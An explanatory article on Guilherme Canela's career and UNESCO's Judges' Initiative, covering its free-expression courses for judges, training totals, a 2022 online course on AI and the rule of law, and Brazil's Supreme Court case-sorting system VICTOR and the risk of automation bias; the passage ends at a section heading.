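# Guilherme Canela, UNESCO's Judges' Initiative and the training of judges on AI

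## What the Judges' Initiative is and what Canela's role has been

The Judges' Initiative is a training programme for people who work in justice systems. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, launched it in Latin America in 2013 to teach judges and prosecutors the international standards on freedom of expression, access to information and the safety of journalists. UNESCO added artificial intelligence to the programme in 2022. Guilherme Canela coordinated UNESCO's work with Latin American justice systems from its office in Montevideo, Uruguay. He later headed its free expression section in Paris, and since January 2025 he has directed a division that deals with digital policy.

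### Why a press-freedom agency trains judges

UNESCO dates from 1945, and its mandate includes fostering "the free flow of ideas by word and image", according to the European Training Platform's *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*, an entry in the EU's directory of courses for legal professionals. Marielza Oliveira, in *Reinforcing AI and Digital Transformation Competencies for Improved Service Delivery*, a set of slides from her time as a UNESCO director, listed UNESCO's means as standard setting, policy advice, capacity building, awareness raising and international cooperation. UNESCO cannot overturn a ruling or discipline a judge, and no school of judges has to teach what it recommends, so it can change how courts decide only by persuading the people who work in them.

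UNESCO calls these people judicial operators, or sometimes judicial actors. The term covers judges, prosecutors, public defenders, court staff and others who work in a justice system. In an invitation to courts and ministries, UNESCO (2023) also counted electoral courts, human rights ombudsmen and law clerks. The breadth makes sense, because a judge can rule on a murdered reporter's case only after a prosecutor has brought it.

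UNESCO began working with the courts in large part because journalists were being murdered. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Marks 10th Anniversary of Initiative to Empower Judges on Free Expression* (2023), repeating the programme's own anniversary material, reports that nearly 100 journalists a year are killed in the course of their work and that most of the killers are unlikely to be punished. In 2012 the heads of the UN agencies adopted a Plan of Action on the Safety of Journalists and the Issue of Impunity, which UNESCO leads. UNESCO's *Global Toolkit for Judicial Actors* (2021) presents training judges as a way to carry out that plan.

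UNESCO gave another reason for working with judges in its review of the programme's first decade. *10 Years of UNESCO's Judges' Initiative*, The Communication Initiative's summary of the review, quotes a passage arguing that judges in many countries are far more independent than other officials, so their decisions can put international standards into practice where a ministry might not. This is a good reason, but the same independence limits what the programme can achieve, because UNESCO cannot tell judges how to rule either.

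*UNESCO's Judges' Initiative* (2022), an article in the Max Planck Yearbook of United Nations Law, gives the fullest statement of the programme's reasoning. Its catalogue record lists UNESCO as the author's institution but gives no personal name, so the article counts as UNESCO's account of its own work, not Canela's. The article argues that courts must protect free expression because they guard the rule of law and free expression is a precondition for other rights. The rule of law is the principle that everyone, including the state, answers to public laws that are enforced equally and applied by independent judges. To protect free expression, judges need to know the international standards and the rulings of the regional human rights courts. The article adds that the judiciary must itself act with full transparency.

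Anyone deciding a speech case under human rights law needs the three-part test, which applies whenever a state limits expression, whether by a ban, a fine, a prison sentence or an order to take something down. First, a law must set the limit clearly enough for people to know beforehand what they may not say. Second, the limit must serve a legitimate aim. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the subject, has a short list of these: other people's rights and reputations, national security, public order, public health and morals. Third, the limit must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that no milder measure would work and the damage to speech is not out of scale with the benefit.

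Suppose a newspaper wrongly accuses a mayor of taking bribes, and a court closes the newspaper. There is a defamation statute, and protecting the mayor's reputation is legitimate. The closure still fails the test, because a correction or modest damages would have repaired the mayor's reputation without closing the newspaper.

### Canela's posts

Canela researched the media before he worked with judges. He has a degree in international relations from the University of Brasília and a master's in political science from the University of São Paulo. For eight years he coordinated media research at ANDI, a children's rights news agency, where he was responsible for surveys of how the press covered subjects such as education, violence and drugs, according to *CANELA Guilherme*, a biography from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

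He then spent eight years in Montevideo as UNESCO's regional adviser on communication and information for Latin America and the Caribbean. According to Paris Peace Forum's *Guilherme Canela de Souza Godoi*, a speaker's biography from November 2024, he was also regional coordinator of UNESCO's initiative on democracy and freedom of expression in Latin American judicial systems during those years. His other duties included serving as UNESCO's contact point for journalists' safety and as secretary of the regional committee of Memory of the World, UNESCO's programme for documentary heritage.

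UNESCO (2019) confirms that the Montevideo office coordinated the Judges' Initiative together with UNESCO's other offices in Latin America, but does not name Canela. Together, the two accounts support calling him the programme's coordinator in the region where it began, but not its founder. His biographies do not give the years in which he held the Montevideo post, so it is unclear whether he was in charge from the first course onwards.

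He then became chief of the Section for Freedom of Expression and Safety of Journalists at headquarters in Paris. He held the post by May 2023, when he signed a letter under that title, and still held it in November 2024. The section covers the same subject as the original Judges' Initiative, so he moved from courses in one region to free-expression work worldwide. The post is weaker evidence of his part in the AI training, because its title does not mention AI and none of the biographies credits him with the AI programme for judges that UNESCO began in 2022.

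Since January 2025 Canela has run the Division for Digital Inclusion and Policies and Digital Transformation, also in Paris. He is also secretary of the Information for All Programme, an intergovernmental body within UNESCO, according to OERcamp's *Guilherme Canela* (2025). The best description of the director's work is of his predecessor's time in the job. *Marielza Oliveira*, from the electronic government conference ICEGOV, describes her as leading UNESCO's support to member states on access to information, digital inclusion, digital transformation and the protection of documentary heritage, and observing international networks on internet policy, including one about AI. Canela may have inherited all or only some of these duties. The biography in SDG Academy's *Guilherme Canela Godoi* lists all three of his UNESCO posts but does not mention the judges' programme. His present job deals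 more directly with AI but, at least on paper, less with the courts.

### From Latin America to 160 countries

The programme started with a pilot course in Mexico. This led to a massive open online course (MOOC), which is free and has no cap on enrolment. By 2019 the online courses covered Ibero-America (Spain, Portugal and the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries of Latin America).

The Communication Initiative dates the expansion to Africa to 2017. UNESCO worked through the regional human rights courts, whose rulings national judges have reason to follow. It signed an agreement with the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights in August 2018 and one with the Inter-American Court in October 2019, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO supports Columbia Freedom of Expression's online conference* (2021), a reprinted UNESCO announcement. By 2023 it also had agreements with the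 East African Court of Justice and the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS. With the African Court, UNESCO also ran a training of trainers, which prepares participants to teach other judges. The Guardian Nigeria reported that 28 judges and magistrates attended, from twelve countries ranging from Senegal to South Africa. An online course reaches far more people directly, so this method depends on whether the 28 go on to teach others.

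At its General Conference in late 2021, UNESCO announced a partnership with ENFAM, Brazil's national school of judges, and the Brazilian delegation to train judicial operators from the Portuguese-speaking countries of Africa. South-South Galaxy's *Strengthening the Capacities of the Judiciary in Portuguese-speaking Countries in Africa* (2022) describes a training planned for 23–27 May 2022 at ENFAM's headquarters in Brasília. UNESCO had just published its African toolkit on free-expression law in Portuguese, so teaching material was available.

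The programme also has a branch for prosecutors. In 2020, UNESCO and the International Association of Prosecutors (IAP) published guidelines on handling crimes against journalists, which are now available in 19 languages. Under the guidelines, prosecutors should, among other things, examine whether the crime is connected to the victim's reporting, according to an item about Uzbekistan in India Education Diary's *UNESCO highlights the role of courts in guaranteeing freedom of expression*. An online course based on the guidelines opened in February 2023 and had trained more than 1,660 people from over 90 countries by that autumn, according to the association itself (IAP, 2023).

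The course most clearly linked to Canela during his Paris years is the 2023 MOOC on free expression, which UNESCO made with the Bonavero Institute of Human Rights, part of Oxford's law faculty. He and Kate O'Regan, the institute's director, signed the invitation of 2 May 2023. It went to ministers of justice and the presidents of supreme courts, bar associations, judges' schools and magistrates' unions, with a request to pass it on. The course ran for five weeks, from 29 May to 30 June, in the six official UN languages and Portuguese. An English-only version had run in 2021.

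The course had one module a week. The first covered treaty law, the second the limits that a state may place on expression, the third access to information and the fourth the safety of journalists. The last, on "digitalisation", covered how existing law applies to speech online, and its published description does not mention AI. Academics, most of them from Oxford, convened the weekly webinars. Nazila Ghanea, who was also the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, convened the one on limits. Canela's signature shows that his section backed the course, but not that he created the teaching.

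The partners repeated the course in October and November 2026 with the same five modules. According to the Bonavero Institute of Human Rights' *UNESCO-Oxford Multilingual Massive Open Online Course (MOOC) on Freedom of Expression* (2026), the course takes under two hours a week and is open to journalists, academics and other professionals as well as judicial operators. Free-expression training has thus continued alongside the newer courses on AI.

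### What the totals count

UNESCO keeps a running total of the people it has trained. In mid-2019 it claimed 10,000 judicial operators in Latin America. The International Bar Association's *High Level Panel of Legal Experts on Media Freedom* gives a figure of more than 17,000 in over 60 countries "as of 2019", presumably because it also includes Africa. The total was over 23,000 in October 2021, and UNESCO was still using that number in April 2022. It had risen to 35,000 by the tenth anniversary in September 2023. UNESCO (2024) put it at over 36,000 in May 2024, and UNESCO (2026) at more than 38,000, across some 160 countries, in April 2026.

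These figures are fairly loose counts of participation. UNESCO wrote in 2024 that it had "supported" 36,000 judicial actors, but at other times it has said "trained". The prosecutors' association called the 35,000 "participants", and Media Rights Agenda included civil society representatives among them. The announcements do not separate people who enrolled in an online course from people who finished it. Some people may also be counted twice. In 2019 around 500 graduates of the general free-expression MOOC took a second one about the internet, and UNESCO does not say whether it counted them again.

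The total probably doesn't include people who studied AI. The European Training Platform lists more than 36,000 people under freedom of expression and, under a separate heading, over 5,900 in 142 countries who took the online course on AI and the rule of law. The ten-year review also links its figure of 35,000 to freedom of expression and the safety of journalists. But the big jump in the total came between April 2022 and September 2023, after the AI programme had started, and without a breakdown by course, nobody outside UNESCO can rule out that it includes some AI trainees.

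UNESCO has nonetheless cited the whole total as evidence of AI training. In an April 2026 article about a meeting of senior women judges in Johannesburg, it wrote that the Judges' Initiative had trained more than 38,000 judicial operators, "strengthening judicial capacity to govern AI responsibly". That cannot be true of all of them, because at least 23,000 were already in the count by October 2021, before the AI programme existed. Some of those people will have learned a little about AI, since the early MOOC had a module on new challenges to free expression that touched on it, but learning that AI can threaten speech does not teach a judge how to govern its use in a courtroom.

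### The ten-year review

UNESCO's 15-page review of 2013–2023 is partly an anniversary celebration, but it also usefully sorts the initiative's work into four areas. The first is tools: ten MOOCs, 15 guides and other resources, and support for Columbia University's database of more than 2,700 rulings on free expression. The second is in-person training, including 21 international and regional seminars and trainings of trainers between 2014 and 2022. The third is partnerships: eleven signed agreements with regional courts, national supreme courts and other judicial institutions. The fourth and newest is AI and the rule of law. The review presents this work as a follow-up to the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021.

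The review uses a survey of judges and of people from the media and civil society who had taken part as evidence of impact. It quotes them on the skills they gained, how these helped in their work, and how they used the materials to train others. The last matters most, because it suggests that people trained as trainers do sometimes pass on what they learned. The rest is praise from people who chose to engage with the programme, which shows that they valued it but not that it changed how judges rule.

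According to the review, the initiative still lacked reach in Asia and the Pacific and in the Arab States, and UNESCO hoped to improve this with more languages and closer ties to judicial training institutes. Some of that effort has since come through the AI programme. UNDP's *Strengthening Judicial Capacity on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that UNESCO and the UN Development Programme trained 27 judges from 13 Asia-Pacific countries in Bangkok in December 2025. UNESCO's *Judicial Professionals from the Arab Region Trained on Artificial Intelligence* describes similar work with Qatar's Ministry of Justice.

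UNESCO's other admission is more serious. It said it needed better partnerships to monitor the training's results, especially court decisions that follow the international standards. The programme exists to encourage such decisions. After ten years, UNESCO knew roughly how many people had taken part but had no reliable way to tell how often they applied the training in court.

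## The Ibero-American courses on free expression and the internet

Canela described the programme at length in *Estado democrático de derecho y la gobernanza de la internet* (2019), an article for CELE, a free-expression research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires. Although he coordinated the programme himself, he was fairly blunt about what it had not achieved.

Canela began by complaining about who gets a say in running the internet. In theory, governments, companies, civil society, academics and engineers all take part. But he argued that, on the government side, ministries should not speak for the whole state, because courts and legislatures have different jobs and often different views. UNESCO's programme was partly an attempt to bring judges into that discussion.

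### Choosing the subjects with the courts

Canela dates the strategy to 2013, but the first event he describes is a seminar in Rio de Janeiro in April 2014. UNESCO organised it with Brazil's Supreme Court and two special rapporteurs on freedom of expression, independent experts who monitor that right for the UN and for the Inter-American human rights system. One purpose was to agree with the region's judges on what the programme should teach. The internet was one of the topics from then on, and the partners decided to start with an online course. They ran the Mexican pilot that November.

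Canela calls this way of working "co-creation". The Ibero-American network of judicial schools helped to write the courses and teaching materials. The Ibero-American Judicial Summit, where the presidents of the region's supreme courts and judicial councils meet, then validated them. According to *Escuela para Jueces* (Orme, 2018), a UNESCO report, the schools approved the programme's training manual in March 2017 and the Summit endorsed it in April 2018. The court presidents also unanimously recommended the online course to their countries.

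This was sensible because UNESCO had no power over judges, and they would find it harder to dismiss a course that the president of their own supreme court recommended. Governments had their own reasons for joining. Enrique Riera, who headed the body that selects Paraguay's judges when the programme arrived there, told Orme that the main motive was to persuade a sceptical public that the state was serious about judicial independence and its new access-to-information law. He said people knew and respected UNESCO's name.

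### How judges meet the internet

According to Canela, people who work in justice systems deal with the internet in three overlapping ways. The most obvious is that they decide cases about it. Civil, criminal and family judges, as well as specialist courts, face disputes over privacy, child protection, hate speech, false news or online business. Canela worried that judges would turn to punishment first, and wanted the training to show them how to protect rights online as well.

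Judges and prosecutors also use digital material as evidence. A prosecutor may need to know how phone records can locate a suspect, or how encryption and Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website, affect an investigation. Canela noted that the same knowledge helps judges and prosecutors keep their own communications secure.

Judges and courts also use the internet themselves, which raises the questions of whether judges may comment on politics on social media and whether courts should explain their rulings there. These questions had some urgency because, in a 2018 survey that Canela cited, 74% of Latin Americans said they did not trust the justice system. He left open whether better communication would help. He quoted Diego García-Sayán, the UN's rapporteur on judicial independence, who held that judges have the same freedom of expression as other citizens but must use it with restraint.

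Canela's main message about the cases was the UN Human Rights Council's principle that the rights people have offline also apply online. A judge therefore applies the three-part test to a blog much as to a newspaper. But the facts can be very different, and a judge who doesn't know how the network works may misjudge what an order will do. Carolina Botero, a Colombian lawyer who taught at several workshops, told Canela that judges often fell back on their "personal analogue logic" when a case involved technology.

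In April 2020, after moving to Paris, Canela made a related argument about the pandemic. He said in the Knight Center for Journalism in the Americas' article *Course on freedom of expression for judicial operators* that governments had to take emergency measures, but that those decisions still needed checks and balances. Judges and prosecutors should be vigilant, and the courts would have the last word on which measures met international standards. The article gives the example of a decree in Honduras that had suspended several articles of the constitution for seven days, including the guarantee of free expression. Canela's argument depends on courts that stay open and are willing to rule against a government during a crisis, and a seven-day suspension may well be over before any court does so.

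### Seven strategies

Canela lists seven things that the programme did:

- It ran a general online course on the programme's three original subjects.
- It published UNESCO's *Caja de herramientas para escuelas judiciales iberoamericanas* (2017), a 300-page manual for training trainers. In 2019 Uruguay's national school of judges started a six-month programme with UNESCO's materials, as UNESCO reported that summer.
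- It offered a specialist online course about the internet to people who had finished the general one.
- It helped to build a Spanish-language bank of court rulings on free expression, as part of Columbia University's database. Digital Watch's *The role of judiciary systems and internet governance* records an early count of 170 cases from 16 Latin American countries.
- It held workshops in person.
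- It published shorter guides, such as one on relations between judges and the press and another on social media and elections.
- It encouraged judges to attend meetings on internet governance.

In November 2019, Canela moderated a session in Berlin at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN conference. According to the captions in the Forum's *Rule of Law as a key concept in the digital ecosystem* (2019), he remarked that judges were rarely seen there. He had brought a Brazilian appeal judge, a judge of the European Court of Human Rights and the president of the ECOWAS court.

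### The main online course

UNESCO ran the general course with the Inter-American rapporteur's office and the Knight Center, a journalism institute at the University of Texas at Austin that supplied the online platform. The course's academic coordinator was Catalina Botero, dean of law at the University of Los Andes in Colombia and the Inter-American rapporteur from 2008 to 2014. By 2020 she was teaching it with Edison Lanza, then the rapporteur. Canela seems to have played a small part in the teaching that year, as the syllabus lists a video by him in the introduction.

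That syllabus, the Knight Center for Journalism in the Americas' *Marco Jurídico Internacional de la libertad de expresión* (2020), sets out six weekly modules. After an introduction to human rights law, the course covered violence against journalists, the limits on expression and the use of criminal law, the internet, access to information, and diversity in the media. The lectures were about ten minutes long, but participants were told to expect at least six hours of reading and two of discussion a week, or 48 hours in all. The Oxford free-expression course of 2026 takes less than a quarter as much time each week.

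To earn a certificate, participants had to score over 70% in every weekly quiz, not just on average, and post at least three times in each module's forum. Posts such as "I agree" did not count. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that its holder understood the material, but Canela doesn't report how many people earned one.

By his count, 9,500 people from more than twenty countries had taken the course, and he describes them as mostly judges. But in Orme's report, from the year before, only 1,836 of the 6,553 participants were judges, or about 28%. Another 3,091 were court staff, and the rest were prosecutors, public defenders and others. Training court staff is still useful, since some of them research cases and help to draft rulings, but the number of judges reached was much smaller than 9,500.

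Canela says the internet module was among the most popular. It covered whether platforms should be held responsible for what their users post, when a state may filter or block content, and how the network is built. According to the syllabus, a judge who restricts expression online must consider how the restriction would affect the way the network works, as well as the usual legal requirements.

### An illustration: blocking a website

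A hypothetical case shows why the technical part matters. One page of a 5,000-page website displays a woman's stolen medical records, and she asks a judge to order the country's internet providers to block the whole site.

The judge first needs a law that clearly allows courts to block websites and says when they may do so. If the law only lets a court order the removal of unlawful content, the request fails at once. Suppose there is such a law. The aim is legitimate because the woman has a right to privacy, but the judge should make sure she isn't really trying to silence something else on the site.

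The request is hard to justify as necessary. The 2020 syllabus divides this part of the test into whether a measure is useful, needed and strictly proportionate. Blocking would be useful, since most people in the country could no longer open the page. But it isn't needed if the judge can order the site's owner, or the company that hosts it, to delete the page. Deletion would protect the woman better, because it would also work abroad, and it would leave the other 4,999 pages online.

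If the owner and the host both refuse, the judge may consider ordering internet providers to block just that page. Providers usually can't do this on an encrypted connection, because they can see which site a person visits but not which page. The judge then has to block the whole site or none of it, and must weigh one serious violation of privacy against 4,999 lawful pages. On these facts, the judge should normally refuse to block the site. A block would be easier to defend if most of the site consisted of stolen medical records.

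A block can also cut off more than its target. Many websites can share one IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the network. At the Berlin session, the Internet Society's regional director said that a judge who ordered one blog's IP address blocked had cut off 40 million other blogs. Darian Pavli, the European judge, described his court's ruling against Turkey, which had blocked all of YouTube over about ten videos. The court called this "collateral censorship".

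### The specialist course and Facebook's support

The Internet Society, a non-profit with roots in the engineering community that built the internet, ran the specialist course with UNESCO in 2019. Rosas (2019) announced the course, which had room for 1,000 people, in *Internet Society and UNESCO Offer a Capacity Building Program for Judges*. In the announcement, Canela explained that graduates of the main course had clearly wanted to learn more about the internet.

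414 people took part, in Spanish, English or Portuguese. From April to July they studied six modules adapted from the Internet Society's course on the internet's history and future. Only one module was mainly about law, and the others covered topics like technical standards and the organisations that run the network. The 126 people who completed this phase, about 30%, went on to online seminars about self-regulation by companies, free expression, content blocking and encryption.

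One of the four outside speakers at these seminars, María Cristina Capelo, came from Facebook. In a footnote, Canela also thanks Facebook and a UNESCO grant programme for supporting the course. Facebook most likely helped to pay for it, although he gives no sum. Neither Rosas's announcement nor UNESCO's own report on the course that summer mentioned the company.

Facebook had a direct interest in what judges thought about these subjects. At the Berlin session, its public policy manager for Brazil described two questions then before the country's Supreme Court: whether platforms should remain free of liability for users' posts unless the platforms disobey a court order, and whether courts could block messaging apps such as WhatsApp, which Facebook owns, in a dispute about encryption. She said Facebook was proud to support the training because judges could not be expected to know such technical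 subjects already.

Should a company help to teach judges about questions on which it is fighting in court? In *Justice is not for sale*, Satterthwaite, the UN's current rapporteur on judicial independence, warns about corporations that lobby sitting judges to make them more receptive to their aims. Paying for a UNESCO course is much milder than that, and there are arguments for it. Facebook's staff know how Facebook works, and judges also heard from Carolina Botero, who directed a Colombian digital rights group. No evidence has emerged that Facebook chose the content or changed anyone's ruling.

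The content still suited Facebook. Canela lists "the non-liability of intermediaries" among the subjects of the programme's materials, and platforms are the intermediaries with the most to gain from it. There is a free-speech case for the principle. Pavli, who wanted platforms to do more about harmful posts, warned that excessive pressure would lead them to censor too much. But a judge who hears that case in a course supported by Facebook has reason to wonder whether anyone was invited to argue against it. None of the four speakers represented people harmed by online posts. UNESCO should at least have named Facebook when it invited judges to apply, and it would have been better to find the money elsewhere.

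### The workshops

UNESCO and the judicial schools also held workshops for more than 1,400 people in fourteen countries. The workshops usually lasted about three days and followed the training manual, often with added sessions on digital evidence and judges' own use of social media. According to Canela, participants always asked for the internet to be included.

Much of the teaching used real cases. At a workshop in Asunción, Paraguay, in November 2017, about fifty participants discussed a Chilean lawsuit that had stopped the screening of Martin Scorsese's film *The Last Temptation of Christ* on the ground that it offended Catholics. The Inter-American Court had later ruled that the ban violated the American Convention on Human Rights. Paraguayan judges could see from the case how a regional court might overturn one of their own rulings. One of them, Pedro Mayor, told Orme that his only criticism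 was that the course was too short.

### Canela's verdict

Canela ended his article with good and bad news. The good news was that judges and prosecutors were very interested in digital rights, wanted to learn more, and said they had begun to use the international standards at work.

People with full-time jobs signed up for a demanding course year after year, and hundreds came back for another, which is solid evidence of demand. There is much less evidence that participants used what they learned, and most of it comes from anonymous evaluations that the Knight Center collected after the main course. One participant, who worked at an electoral court, wrote that the course had provided tools "that I applied immediately" in deciding some cases about campaign speech and propaganda.

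Anonymity makes it easier to criticise a course, so the praise is probably sincere. The evaluations are also good evidence that participants most wanted to study social media and false news next. But nobody can look up an anonymous judge's rulings to see whether they changed. Canela selected the quotations, and he doesn't say how many people answered or how many reported using what they had learned. Those who got little from the course may not have bothered to reply.

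In a more specific example from Orme's report, a Paraguayan court convicted a former mayor in December 2017 of ordering the murder of Pablo Medina, a reporter who had been investigating the mayor's links to drug trafficking. One of the judges had attended a UNESCO workshop in 2015 and later told colleagues that it had helped in treating the killing as an attack on press freedom rather than an ordinary homicide. This is better evidence because it concerns a known case, but Orme got the judge's account second-hand, and the court might well have convicted the mayor anyway.

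The initial training of judges and prosecutors still left out digital rights, so unprepared people were entering the courts faster than a voluntary course could reach them. Participants also told Canela that their governments generally kept them out of discussions about the internet. Most seriously, a quick search of the programme's own case-law bank turned up a significant number of internet rulings that did not follow international standards.

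Such a search cannot show how common bad rulings were, because the bank holds selected cases. Canela also doesn't say whether any of the judges who made those rulings had taken the course. UNESCO and its partners could have found out, because they had the names of the people who enrolled and the rulings were already in the bank.

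## The first AI course and the toolkit for judges

The idea of teaching judges about AI came up in 2020 at the Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI and the rule of law, according to Prateek Sibal, who led AI projects in UNESCO's digital transformation section. Sibal credited the idea to UNESCO and the other participants together. He was speaking in December 2021 at the Internet Governance Forum's *AI and the Rule of Law in the Digital Ecosystem* (2021), an online session where UNESCO presented the course it was building.

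The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit that hosts the Roundtable, became UNESCO's main partner in the course. Isabela Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, had spoken at the 2020 meeting, and Benes Aldana, president of the National Judicial College in the United States, had worked with the Roundtable for three years. But Sibal did not describe any judicial involvement as formal as that in Ibero-America, where the summit of court presidents validated the courses.

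The idea for the training is about a year older than UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics, although UNESCO later presented the training as a follow-up to it. The Recommendation gave the training official backing by calling for judges to become better able to decide cases involving AI.

### Sibal's four lines of work

Most of Sibal's plan came from the existing programme. UNESCO would form partnerships with regional and international courts and with associations of judges and prosecutors, and would help national judicial schools train their own teachers. It would also produce toolkits, online courses, curricula, webinars and workshops, as Sibal said the Judges' Initiative had already done for its older subjects. The European Training Platform lists very similar methods for the free-expression training, including adding modules to the judicial schools' own curricula.

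The new part was the use of technology to run courts. Sibal said that AI could improve access to justice and make courts run more smoothly, and that UNESCO would work on this through shared repositories, though he gave few details. This was a big change, because the earlier courses had covered judges' use of social media but nobody had suggested using it to help run the courts. UNESCO would now help courts adopt AI as well as teach them to be wary of it.

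Later in the session, Sibal added that UNESCO should work with lawyers who might bring cases about AI, because judges cannot develop the law on a subject until someone sues. Aldana offered to have his college host a collection of AI rulings.

Canela does not seem to have had a part in any of this, and the evidence suggests that the AI training was the work of Sibal's team. He did not speak at the 2021 session, and the detailed credits of the toolkit that followed do not include him. They list Sibal and three colleagues as running the project and seven other UNESCO staff as reviewers. The closest link is that part of the money for the AI course came from a donor programme for free expression and journalists' safety, the subjects of the section he headed by May 2023. He may have had a say in how UNESCO spent that money, but that is a guess.

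### The 2022 course

The online course opened in 2022. According to IAU's *Unesco MOOC Artificial Intelligence and The Rule of Law*, UNESCO and The Future Society developed it with support from the National Judicial College, the standards association of the engineers' institute IEEE, and Cetic.br, a Brazilian centre that collects data on how people use digital technology. The Open Society Foundations and UNESCO's free-expression donors paid for the course.

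The European Commission's *UNESCO Massive Open Online Course* describes the six modules:

- The introduction explained why digital technology matters to courts, with material on access to justice in Africa and during the pandemic.
- The module on adoption covered what courts might gain from AI, how to assess the risks, and cases from investigations, policing and legal proceedings.
- The module on online courts compared British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles disputes over the internet, with China's "smart courts".
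- The module on algorithmic bias dealt with discrimination.
- The human rights module covered free expression, privacy and equality.
- The last module was about AI ethics and governance, and how people in the justice system could put general principles into practice.

Free expression had been the main subject of the earlier courses, but in this one it was one topic in one module. Tawfik Jelassi, UNESCO's assistant director-general for communication and information, still said at a session in May 2024 that UNESCO's work with judges ultimately aimed to create conditions in which media professionals could do their jobs, according to Diplo's record of the session, *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024). That is a reasonable description of a course on crimes against journalists, but a stretch for one on online courts and court software, however useful that course may be.

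The AI course also taught a different kind of skill from the three-part test, which judges could apply directly to a case. UNESCO planned to cover cases in which AI affects human rights, but stated in its leaflet that the course would not consider how AI affects substantive law, meaning the rules on who owes what to whom. Yet Aldana had based a large part of his argument for training judges on those rules. He had talked about patients harmed by a faulty AI diagnosis, defamatory text written by a machine, and crashes involving self-driving cars, where a judge might have to decide whether the owner, the manufacturer or the software developer was liable.

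Leaving this out was defensible because negligence law differs between countries and the course had to work in seven languages. But the omission made the course focus more on how courts themselves use AI.

IndiaAI, an Indian government website, reported that the course had 20 speakers, including sitting judges from supreme courts and human rights courts. Participants watched lectures, took short assessments, and received a certificate if they completed every module.

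Jelassi put the number of participants at close to 6,000, and the EU's course directory gives a similar total, but neither gives the number who finished. In the 2019 internet course, about 30% of participants completed the first phase. The same rate here would mean roughly 1,800 people, but the courses were too different for this to be more than a rough guess. UNESCO must know how many certificates it and its partners issued, and that number would be more informative than the participant total it publicises.

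### VICTOR, the Brazilian Supreme Court's sorting system

At the 2021 session, Ferrari used the Supreme Court of Brazil, her own country, as an example to explain what could go wrong. She has also written about the court's AI system, VICTOR, in *Um olhar sobre Victor, a inteligência artificial do Supremo Tribunal Federal*, a book chapter with Daniel Becker.

Brazil had around 80 million lawsuits under way, and some 60,000 appeals a year were reaching the Supreme Court. To limit the flow, Brazilian law requires an appeal to have "general repercussion", meaning it must raise a question that matters to society and not only to the parties. Once the court has settled such a question, it can send later appeals about it back to the lower courts. Ferrari said court staff took 44 minutes to check whether a new appeal raised a question the court had already settled, and VICTOR took about 5 seconds.

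*Inteligência Artificial* (Salomão, Tauk and colleagues, 2023), a study based on visits to Brazilian courts in 2022, explains what VICTOR does in those 5 seconds. It first turns scanned pages into text that a computer can read. It then finds where each document in the file begins and ends, and picks out the five types that the court uses most, such as the judgment under appeal. Finally, it compares the appeal with the 27 most common general-repercussion themes and suggests one or more that fit, but it does not draft a ruling.

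Staff spent much of the 44 minutes finding the right documents, because courts across the country sent files in different formats. *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (2018), an early paper from the project, describes pages with stamps, stains and handwritten notes. Four lawyers labelled 6,814 documents by hand to train the software to tell them apart.

### Ferrari's objections

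Ferrari wasn't against the technology. Some Brazilian lawsuits last 30 years or more, and she said justice that slow is not justice at all. But she had two objections to how the court was using VICTOR.

Her first concern was that the court did not tell parties that VICTOR had sorted their appeals, so they could not challenge its part in the decisions.

Ferrari's second objection was to the usual reply that VICTOR only makes suggestions, which a civil servant has to approve. She said this is not enough. People tend to agree with a machine because its answer seems scientific, she argued, even though the machine has learned from data produced by a biased society.

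She called this tendency "algorithmic bias", but the usual name is automation bias. Algorithmic bias normally means that a system's results are skewed, for example against women or a racial minority. The two problems need different remedies, because a court can reduce algorithmic bias by correcting the data or the software, but a clerk may still approve the remaining errors without checking them. The moderator, UNESCO's Vanessa Dreier, replied that the new course had a whole module on algorithmic bias. That module was about discrimination, so it matched Ferrari's term better than the problem she had described.

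Suppose that VICTOR's suggestions are right 95 times out of 100. An employee who reads every file in full will spend most of the day confirming correct suggestions. After a few weeks it is tempting to skim, and the five wrong suggestions look just like the others. If VICTOR wrongly matches someone's appeal to a settled question and nobody notices, the court may send the case back without considering what was new in it.

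Salomão and colleagues reported that employees reviewed VICTOR's suggestions the same way they analysed appeals that had not gone through the system, so the court could not yet measure any significant gain in productivity. This is reassuring about the safeguard, but it undermines the claim about speed, because a person still did the work after VICTOR's 5 seconds. If the court wants to save most of the 44 minutes, its staff will have to check less, which is when automation bias becomes most dangerous.

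The evidence for careful checking is also fairly weak, because the study relied on the courts' own answers to a questionnaire. The court tracks how accurately VICTOR classifies appeals, but those scores don't measure how carefully staff review its work. A better test would be to slip in some wrong suggestions and count how many the staff catch.

### What became of VICTOR

Ferrari said in 2021 that the court was still testing VICTOR. Salomão and colleagues say it was introduced in 2020 and list it as in production. They say it needs constant retraining to recognise new themes because it was trained on appeals filed between 2014 and 2017.

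The court has since added other systems. Barroso and Mello (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*, list VICTOR among four AI tools at the Supreme Court and state that humans supervise all of them. One tool groups similar cases, and another, MarIA, uses generative AI to write summaries and reports. MarIA can also propose a draft decision, but Barroso chose not to release that feature while he was president of the court. He thought the idea was not mature enough and the court lacked a strict code of ethics for it, though he expects such use to become inevitable.

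Brazil's rules now address automation bias directly. The National Council of Justice, which makes policy for the country's courts, approved a new resolution on AI in February 2025, after a public hearing the previous September (CNJ, 2025). According to Barroso and Mello, the resolution requires continuous training for judges and staff and forbids courts to use AI without human supervision. Ferrari had already found human supervision to be an insufficient safeguard, but training should help if it gives people practice at spotting a machine's mistakes.

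Her complaint about secrecy has had less effect. Under the resolution, a court must log its use of AI internally, but it need not mention this in the decision. The council also has no authority over the Supreme Court, although Barroso and Mello write that the court follows similar standards. A party could still lose an appeal without learning from the decision that VICTOR had sorted it. Adding a sentence to each affected ruling would fix this with almost no effort, and it is hard to see a good reason for leaving it optional.

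### The 2023 toolkit

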